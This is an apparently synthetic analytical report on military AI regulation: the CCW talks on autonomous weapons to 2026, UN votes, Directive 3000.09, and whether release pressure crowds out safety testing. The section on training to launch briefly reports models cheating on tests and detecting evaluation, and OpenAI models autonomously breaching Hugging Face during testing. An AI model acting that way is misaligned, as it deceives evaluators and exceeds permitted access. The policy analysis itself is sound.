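# Government Regulation of Military AI and the Effect of Release Pressure on AI Safety Work

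## Two questions: late rules for military AI and lost time for safety

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether it steers a weapon or drafts an office memo. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists autonomous weapons, software that supports decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. States have held talks on one part of this field, weapons that choose their own targets, for more than ten years. Over the same period private companies came to build the most capable AI systems, and armed forces began to buy them. Two claims about these developments recur:

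1. States have been slow to make rules for military AI, while companies released, and armed forces adopted, ever more capable systems. (Call this the lag claim.)
2. The pace of commercial release takes time, staff and authority away from safety work at AI developers. (Call this the crowding-out claim.)

Safety work here means the testing, research, safeguards and review meant to stop a model from causing harm. Release pressure is the push to ship a model by a certain date because of rivals, customers or investors.

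The claims that regulation of military AI is slow and that release pressure takes time away from safety testing both depend on a comparison. The first requires something to compare the pace of regulation with, and the second requires some idea of how much testing there would otherwise have been. People who agree on every date and number can still disagree about both claims if they use different baselines.

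### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition does not require AI, and some classifications even include landmines, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. AI dominates the debate because machine learning could let such weapons work in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

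The definition depends on what the operator leaves to the machine, so it is hard to apply from the outside. Noah Tan gives an example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. That makes it a semi-autonomous weapon in practice. A new operating procedure that left this decision to the drone would make it an autonomous weapon, even if the drone itself did not change.

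A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun write that such software filters and flags information, forecasts events such as enemy troop movements, and recommends actions. They divide military targeting into four phases, in which commanders set goals, staff identify targets and draw up lists, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, while decision-support systems can shape any phase, including the choice of who goes on the list.

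The two technologies also differ in how they lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may fire at once, whereas someone has to act on a decision-support system's mistake before it causes harm. How much protection that person provides depends on how much they check, and people tend to trust a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a passive approver, which makes the two technologies harder to distinguish. However, the ICRC accepted in a submission to the United Nations that well-designed decision-support systems may help to reduce civilian harm.

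General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI models sold for many uses. Armed forces now buy them in quantity. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, mentions plans to add Grok, the chatbot model from Elon Musk's xAI, to those networks. Much of the use will be clerical. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, also planned AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A purchased model that runs such an agent becomes part of a decision-support system, even if its developer did not intend that use.

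Governments have paid much more attention to autonomous weapons than to other military AI. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 replied to a similar request in 2025 about the rest of military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, interpret the difference as a sign that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. They also describe a clear separation at the UN between military and civilian AI, with the new scientific panel on AI limited to non-military uses. General-purpose models don't fit this separation well because hospitals and armies use the same product.

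### Four kinds of rule

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A national directive is an order from a government to its own forces. The best-known one on military AI is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attack. The directive does not apply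 to cyber capabilities, mines, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to leave out much decision-support software.

Governments can write and replace directives quickly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to go beyond the directive by adopting a national law and working for a treaty, partly because directives are so easy to replace.

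A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and officials cannot set it aside on their own authority. The Department of War set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive non-statutory requirements. The board can waive a testing requirement that rests only on department policy, but not one that Congress has written into law. Statutes can also exempt the military. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) notes that the Advancing American AI Act exempts the Pentagon from the inventory in which federal agencies report their uses of AI.

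A contract term is a condition agreed between a company and an armed force. The company can use one to forbid certain uses of its model, and the armed force can use one to rule out such limits. The Pentagon's strategy gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. The White House told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Contract terms take effect faster than any other kind of rule, but they bind only the parties who sign them.

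International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, underlies all of these. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm, and the ICRC holds that it applies to every means of warfare, including AI. An armed force that uses AI without a specific rule in place is therefore still bound by law. The lag claim is about rules written specifically for AI, so regulatory lag here means the time between a technology's use and the first rule that specifically governs that use.

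### Three tests of "slow"

**Was there a specific rule when the technology was first used?** This is the most natural test, but the dates of the first use and the first specific rule are both open to dispute. Tan notes in Just Security that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, and was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If so, the Pentagon's 2012 directive came about two decades late. Others would date the first use to the Turkish Kargu-2, which may have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a link to an operator (the manufacturer disputes this), or to the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. In either case the directive came years early, although it binds only American forces and neither weapon is American.

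**Did rules take longer than for earlier weapons?** The delay for autonomous weapons compares favorably when measured from first use, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for generations before the 1997 convention banned them. It looks worse when measured from the start of formal talks, because the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

**Did rules for military AI come later than rules for civilian AI?** The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. A voluntary code from 2025 directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Most large AI companies had signed it by January 2026, according to Bruun and colleagues. No comparable international regime exists for military use of the same models. Yet the American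 directive on autonomous weapons is twelve years older than the AI Act, and in late 2025 the European Commission moved to slow the Act's implementation. A fair comparison would be between rules of the same legal type, such as two statutes or two directives.

### Slowness and refusal

Rules on military AI can be late because governments that want them are slow to agree, or because some governments do not want them, in which case more meetings will not help. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's members failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. By a campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

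The distinction is clearer in American votes at the UN General Assembly, where the United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and opposed its successor in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration and rising geopolitical tension are likely among the reasons. The reversal did not happen because the technology advanced too fast for American diplomats to keep up in those twelve months. The argument that existing law is enough also deserves an answer on its merits, because if it is right, no new rule is needed and there is no lag to measure. The CCW decides by consensus, so one state's refusal delays everyone, and the body can be slow even though several of its members are not.

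### From training to launch

The crowding-out claim concerns a series of steps that is roughly the same at every large developer. The company first trains the model on large amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Next, staff test whether the model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and they try to get around its safeguards. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which risks require which safeguards or a halt.

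Outside organisations may then test the model too, but they depend on the developer's goodwill. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. The developer describes the tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes when it launches the model.

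The worry is that if training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, the steps in between will get less time. Some evaluators think outside testing already comes too late in this sequence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could do harm during training or internal tests. The Axios report appeared a week after OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

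### The test of crowding out

Crowding out is a fall in safety work caused by, and not merely coinciding with, more effort going to release. Let S(p) be the amount of safety work a company does on a given model under release pressure p. The crowding-out claim is that S(high) is less than S(low) for the same model, with everything else equal. Outsiders usually see instead that a company did less safety work on this year's model than on last year's.

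Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. This is consistent with the claim that release pressure cuts into safety work, but it would be unsurprising even if the claim were false. Axios also reports that larger tests need more computing power, that models have outgrown the standard benchmarks, and that models increasingly cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested. Any of these can make testing less thorough even without a deadline. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, attributed the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to companies giving access voluntarily, which is a problem of governance more than of release schedules.

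Days are also a poor measure of safety testing. Forty testers working for five days would put in twice as much labour as five testers working for twenty days. Better tools may do in an afternoon what once took a week, and a company that ships small updates every month may need less testing for each one.

Release pressure can also reduce testing without any drop in recorded testing time. Suppose a company keeps testing for three weeks while its models become much more dangerous, and would have allowed six weeks if no rival had been about to launch. Release pressure has then taken away three weeks of testing, even though the recorded time hasn't changed. Showing that pressure crowds out safety work therefore requires evidence of what would have happened without it. That evidence could come from a comparison between companies under more and less pressure, an experiment that varies the pressure,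 or testimony from people who saw a launch date override a test.

### Where the two claims meet

Armed forces buy general-purpose models that companies build and test on a commercial schedule. The Department of War wants the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release and has made this a primary criterion for buying them. In its strategy, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means, roughly, how reliably a model does what people intend. It also lists test and evaluation among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". When a developer releases a model earlier, the military deadline also comes earlier, and the armed forces have a month to catch any problems that skipped tests would have found.

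Military testing might catch problems that a developer missed. The White House called for rigorous testing of the AI systems that agencies adopt, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. Military testers would also need to test for things that a developer preparing a public launch has less reason to check, such as how a model behaves when an enemy feeds it false data. Their time and authority to hold a model back depend on the rules that bind the buyer. At the Pentagon, a board whose purpose is to speed up adoption can waive any of those rules that Congress has not put into law.

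## International talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons are the only kind of military AI for which states have spent years trying to write an international rule. They have negotiated mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty adopted in 1980. Members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to ban or restrict, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. There are five protocols so far, and the latest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

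### From discussion to draft text

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged governments to declare moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold four days of informal talks, with no power to adopt anything. Diplomats held the talks in Geneva in May 2014 and held further informal talks in 2015 and 2016.

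At the end of 2016 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because too many states had not paid their dues. By 2019 the expert group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, but its work then stalled. At the 2021 Review Conference, which the CCW holds every five years, Switzerland (2021) spoke for 16 states, including Germany, and said that the end of the group's work "disappointed us deeply".

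In 2023 the members gave the group three years to put together the "elements" of an instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected them in a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as delegations commented. The draft took a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In March 2026, with six months of the mandate left, Reuters reported that the chair considered progress urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026).

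The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of the report is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The report's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual one, but excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike it. To comply with humanitarian law, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. They should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against automation bias. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

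The group agreed on no prohibitions beyond those that already follow from general law, although World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* called the group's report the first global accord on autonomous weapons. The ICRC complained in a working paper that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons despite wide support for it. Campaigners made the same complaint about a ban on weapons designed to strike people, and accused the United States, Russia and their allies of weakening the report during the last week.

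### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, because it decides by majority and includes countries that have never joined the CCW. The Assembly's resolutions cannot bind the CCW. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against | Main request |
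|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Further exchanges |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | That the CCW advance to negotiations |

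The vote totals hardly changed in four years, although the 2026 resolution asked for much more than the first one. China abstained in 2026. Progress between the two resolutions was uneven. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, found it extremely disappointing that the 2025 text did not reflect the majority's wish to urgently start negotiating a binding instrument, and regretted that it did not require further informal consultations.

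In July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. He repeated the deadline that October in a joint appeal with the president of the ICRC. When the First Committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons a few weeks later, Atlas of Wars published a campaign network's prediction that the vote would help bring about negotiations. The CCW's calendar now runs to late 2028, so states will miss the deadline by at least two years.

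### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow the expert group's expiring mandate. Three proposals had been made before it opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty quickly. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for three negotiating sessions and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, then proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

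| | Text to be written | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak, as diplomats had predicted to Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia demanded a change to the rules of procedure and blocked the agenda. From Tuesday, delegates therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public, according to the Swiss weekly WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026). The members never adopted an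 agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the preamble of their final declaration because they could not agree on it.

WOZ's reporters saw a compromise begin to take shape at a reception on the Monday evening. Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's adviser on AI and international security, showed a Peruvian colleague a paragraph on his phone. Under it, states would open the way to negotiations now and decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. Wollenmann then took the paragraph to the Americans and the Russians.

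The members agreed to something close to this after 4 a.m. on Saturday, but without the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes its removal to Russia. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said only that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate". The verb matters because a mandate to negotiate a protocol commits the members to try for a treaty, while a group that elaborates an instrument may finish with guidelines.

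Under the final document, the expert group will work by consensus to draft an instrument whose legal nature remains open. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members in 2028. The report must include a recommendation on whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 notes that the new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, since the group will now write the instrument itself, not only its elements. Schialer had proposed the same deadline, and the United States had proposed the same number of meeting days.

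Britain, France and Germany, the largest military powers in western Europe, have never formed a bloc on autonomous weapons. Britain long argued that existing law was enough, and in 2023 it joined the United States and others in proposing draft articles that mostly restated that law. France and Germany suggested a political declaration in 2017 but by 2022 had moved to the two-tier approach, which they presented with five other European states. None of the three voted against the 2026 resolution. British voters may be more supportive of a treaty than their government is. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British voters supported one (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

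Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the conference. The headline omits that some of these states were only open to negotiating such an instrument. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International, gave a similar figure of around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The 163 votes in New York are not a better measure of support for a treaty, because that resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which a government that prefers guidelines could also vote for.

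The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward in a statement quoted in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), but conceded that the main work still lay ahead. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity but saw the large majority for negotiations as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. An unnamed diplomat from a pro-treaty country told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment seems about right given what the consensus rule allowed.

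### How one state can stop a mandate

Consensus in the CCW means that the chair presents a text and the members adopt it if none of them objects. A single state can block the text and does not have to give its reasons.

The rule also gives an objector influence over the wording. The expert group's mandate was running out, and without an agreement at the conference, the group would have had no task in 2027. Supporters of a treaty therefore had to choose between a weak mandate and none. An opponent who knows this can keep demanding concessions until the majority would prefer no agreement. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

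Opponents will have further chances to block a protocol. The expert group must adopt its 2028 report, including the recommendation on legal form, by consensus, and the members must then agree to adopt a protocol. The protocol would enter into force only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

A government that expects to build autonomous weapons has a reason to block a protocol banning them, even though it could decline to join, because treaties also affect countries that stay outside them. The landmine treaty influenced American policy for years although the United States never signed it, partly because American allies had to avoid helping with what the treaty forbids.

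There are arguments for the consensus rule. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules need the participation of the countries with advanced technology, and it preferred effective rules to legally binding provisions. 日本時事新聞 warns in an editorial comment that under a protocol without North Korea, Russia, China and the United States, Japan would take on duties while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. Wollenmann also values the CCW as one of the last forums on humanitarian law in which the United States, Russia and China still work together.

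States can also avoid the consensus rule by taking a treaty to another forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the CCW for autonomous weapons too.

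### Is existing humanitarian law enough?

Russia's position rests on the view that humanitarian law regulates conduct, whatever weapon is used. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market breaks the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, even if no treaty mentions autonomy. The United States added in its working paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments can update a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification.

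The ICRC, which acts as the guardian of humanitarian law, disagrees. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), it argues that existing law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". Users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where, so it is difficult for them to judge before an attack whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. AI makes this worse because its behaviour is harder to predict. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others by target, area, duration and scale. It argues that clear rules would also help developers avoid costly redesigns.

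The ICRC replies to the claim that autonomy can protect civilians by saying that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because civilian deaths also depend on many other things, including how willing commanders are to accept them, and the same commanders might have done more harm with less precise weapons. On the other hand, the American argument depends on autonomy being "properly used", and a treaty is one way to define proper use.

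The September elements create a difficulty for those who think existing law is enough. Every state in the expert group, including the United States and Russia, accepted limits on targets, duration and area as ways to comply with humanitarian law. Either the law already requires such limits, in which case armed forces that obey it would lose little by signing a protocol that contains them, or the law has a gap. An opponent of a treaty can answer that sensible limits differ from weapon to weapon. A missile defence system on a warship may need to run for weeks, whereas an armed drone over a city should not. On this view, a government can accept the limits as good practice without making them a universal duty.

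That answer is fairly good against detailed restrictions but less good against a ban on unpredictable weapons. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so such a ban would mostly clarify which autonomous systems the prohibition covers. The ICRC's other proposed ban goes further, because existing law permits attacks on enemy fighters, including by a machine that correctly identifies them. Its supporters cannot rely on gaps in the law and need the ethical argument that people should not leave decisions over life and death to machines.

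The new mandate leaves the dispute with the expert group, which must consider whether humanitarian law needs to be codified and developed for autonomous weapons. Until it finishes, existing humanitarian law is the only binding international safeguard, though a few countries also have national directives. ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* predicted this situation if talks stalled.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

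Earlier treaties give some idea of how long such negotiations take. The first proposal for each treaty is hard to date, so the table uses as its starting point the first joint initiative by governments for lasers and the start of the main international campaign for the other weapons.

| Weapon | First proposal | Agreed text | Years | Forum | Already in wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 9 | CCW | No |
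| Anti-personnel mines | 1992 | 1997 | 5 | Separate process led by Canada | Yes |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | 2008 | 5 | Separate process led by Norway | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | None yet | 14 so far | CCW | Disputed, depends on the definition |

By this measure, the talks on autonomous weapons are the slowest. A different starting point would change the ranking, because Sweden and several other states proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster weapons in 1974, which was 34 years before the cluster munitions treaty.

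The supporters of both quick treaties also gave up on consensus. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister invited willing governments to conclude a ban within about a year, and they agreed on a text in eleven months. On cluster munitions, the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway opened its own talks three months later, and the text was ready in May 2008. Wide use of the weapons did not prevent either treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The landmine treaty has many members, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia.

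The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted as a CCW protocol before use of the weapons became widespread. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026. States thought this specific ban worthwhile even though the general rule against unnecessary suffering arguably covered the weapons already. But blinding lasers were an easier case than autonomous weapons, because the protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies gave up little by ratifying it since they kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to drones, missiles, boats and guns, and several large armed forces are basing plans on it.

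### Voluntary rules

Some governments have looked for faster results outside treaty law. The Netherlands and South Korea began holding summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. These summits cover all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks leave out. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China both refused.

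The United States had used the first summit to launch its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The United States published a revised version with the first group of endorsing states in November 2023, nine months after the launch, and 58 states had joined by the end of 2024. No CCW protocol has moved that quickly, but the speed involved giving up some content. The revised version dropped the first version's commitment to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons.

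These texts partly support the American argument that non-binding rules are quicker. But the A Coruña summit suggests that governments that reject binding rules may reject voluntary ones too. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which created no legal duties and needed no ratification, nine months before recommending a non-binding text to the CCW. A voluntary text on autonomous weapons could fare better because the expert group has already agreed on its elements. However, Russia and China have stayed out of the Political Declaration, and they would not be obliged to follow a CCW guideline either.

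### Telling delay from disagreement

Some of the delay since 2013 had ordinary causes. The expert group lost its first session because of unpaid dues, the pandemic disrupted its work in 2020, and ten days of meetings a year is very little for such a complicated subject.

The proposals of 2026 suggest that meeting time was no longer the main problem. The seven pro-treaty states thought 25 days were enough for a protocol, while the American plan would have allowed about 50 days, spread over five years, for a text with no legal force. Each timetable reflected its sponsors' position in the dispute. The gaps in the September report also suggest that time was not the main problem. The experts agreed on a definition and a list of safeguards but left out the new bans that some governments did not want. If they had simply run out of time, the technical parts would probably have been unfinished too.

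The delegations' motives are hard to establish because they did the decisive bargaining behind closed doors, and the final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. A request for more study may come from a government that needs it or from one that wants to avoid a treaty. Russia may have cared about the European Union's right to speak, or it may have wanted to use up the week's meeting time. The American position is clearer because the United States put its objection to new legal limits in writing.

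Wollenmann told WOZ that diplomacy lags behind the development of AI, which describes the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 quite well. But by November 2026 the delegates in Geneva had an agreed definition, a set of elements and three timetables to choose from, and the supporters of a treaty lacked the consent of Russia and the United States.

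## National and regional law on military AI

A national government can regulate its own armed forces without waiting for other governments to agree. The United States did so for autonomous weapons with Directive 3000.09, which is the strongest evidence against the lag claim. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The CCW's members agreed to hold their first talks a year later. In the online magazine War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive called it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons.

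### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 because technology, the security environment and the department's own structure had changed. The core stayed the same, according to the Pentagon news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The definition of an autonomous weapon also barely changed. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The new wording drops "human" but defines an operator as a person.

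The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile fired at a column that the operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon.

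The directive requires designers to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" possible but does not define the phrase. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but after that it can operate by itself. The directive thus permits autonomous weapons, though it sets some firmer limits. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. The CCW's experts agreed on similar limits only in September 2026.

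The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must retest software after changes. If a weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", as judged by the Pentagon's own officials.

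Autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from three senior officials. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before troops receive the weapon, the officials look at the test results, the training and a completed legal review. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use the weapon against very different targets, the weapon must go through both rounds again.

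The exemption for systems that defend bases and ships applies only when they target equipment, such as incoming missiles. A supervised gun that targets people still needs senior approval. Supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles are exempt on the same condition, and so are non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical force.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The duties on human judgment and testing still apply, but the waiver removes the step at which senior officials check whether the weapon's developers have fulfilled them, so the department relies more than usual on the developers' own assurances.

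### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The Pentagon's public directives website still has the January 2023 text, so the new version appears to be either late or unpublished.

The White House also ordered yearly reviews of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews should shorten regulatory lag, since the last revision took ten years, but they also give officials a regular chance to loosen the rules. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if the new text sped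 up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that links detection to attack, much of which the directive appears to leave out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House bill would make a similar change by extending the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this extension a "big change".

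The White House also ordered a wider policy for all AI in national security systems, and asked officials to keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. A classified annex was due at the same time. The public will therefore see only part of the American rules, and a rule that seems to be missing may be classified.

### What Congress has added

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report on its directive, and has left the content to the department. These requirements are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

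The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, added a requirement that the Pentagon report waivers to the committees in writing within 30 days. The notice must include the weapon's name, the reasons for the waiver and how long it will last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. The committees may still learn of a waiver only after troops have used the weapon.

Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The main safeguard for AI other than weapons is section 1533, which requires a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. The Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so most of the models that troops use in 2026 will probably have been replaced by then.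 The assessment requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could exclude a targeting tool that forty analysts use, even though the tool's mistakes could kill people.

Other sections have similar weaknesses. Section 1513 requires security standards for companies that supply AI, but the Pentagon must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow development. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for much more advanced AI. Three months after the deadline, there was no public sign that the committee existed, but it may still have been set up, since the act does not require an announcement. According to Lawfare, two further sections require intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of their AI systems and to set testing standards based on risk.

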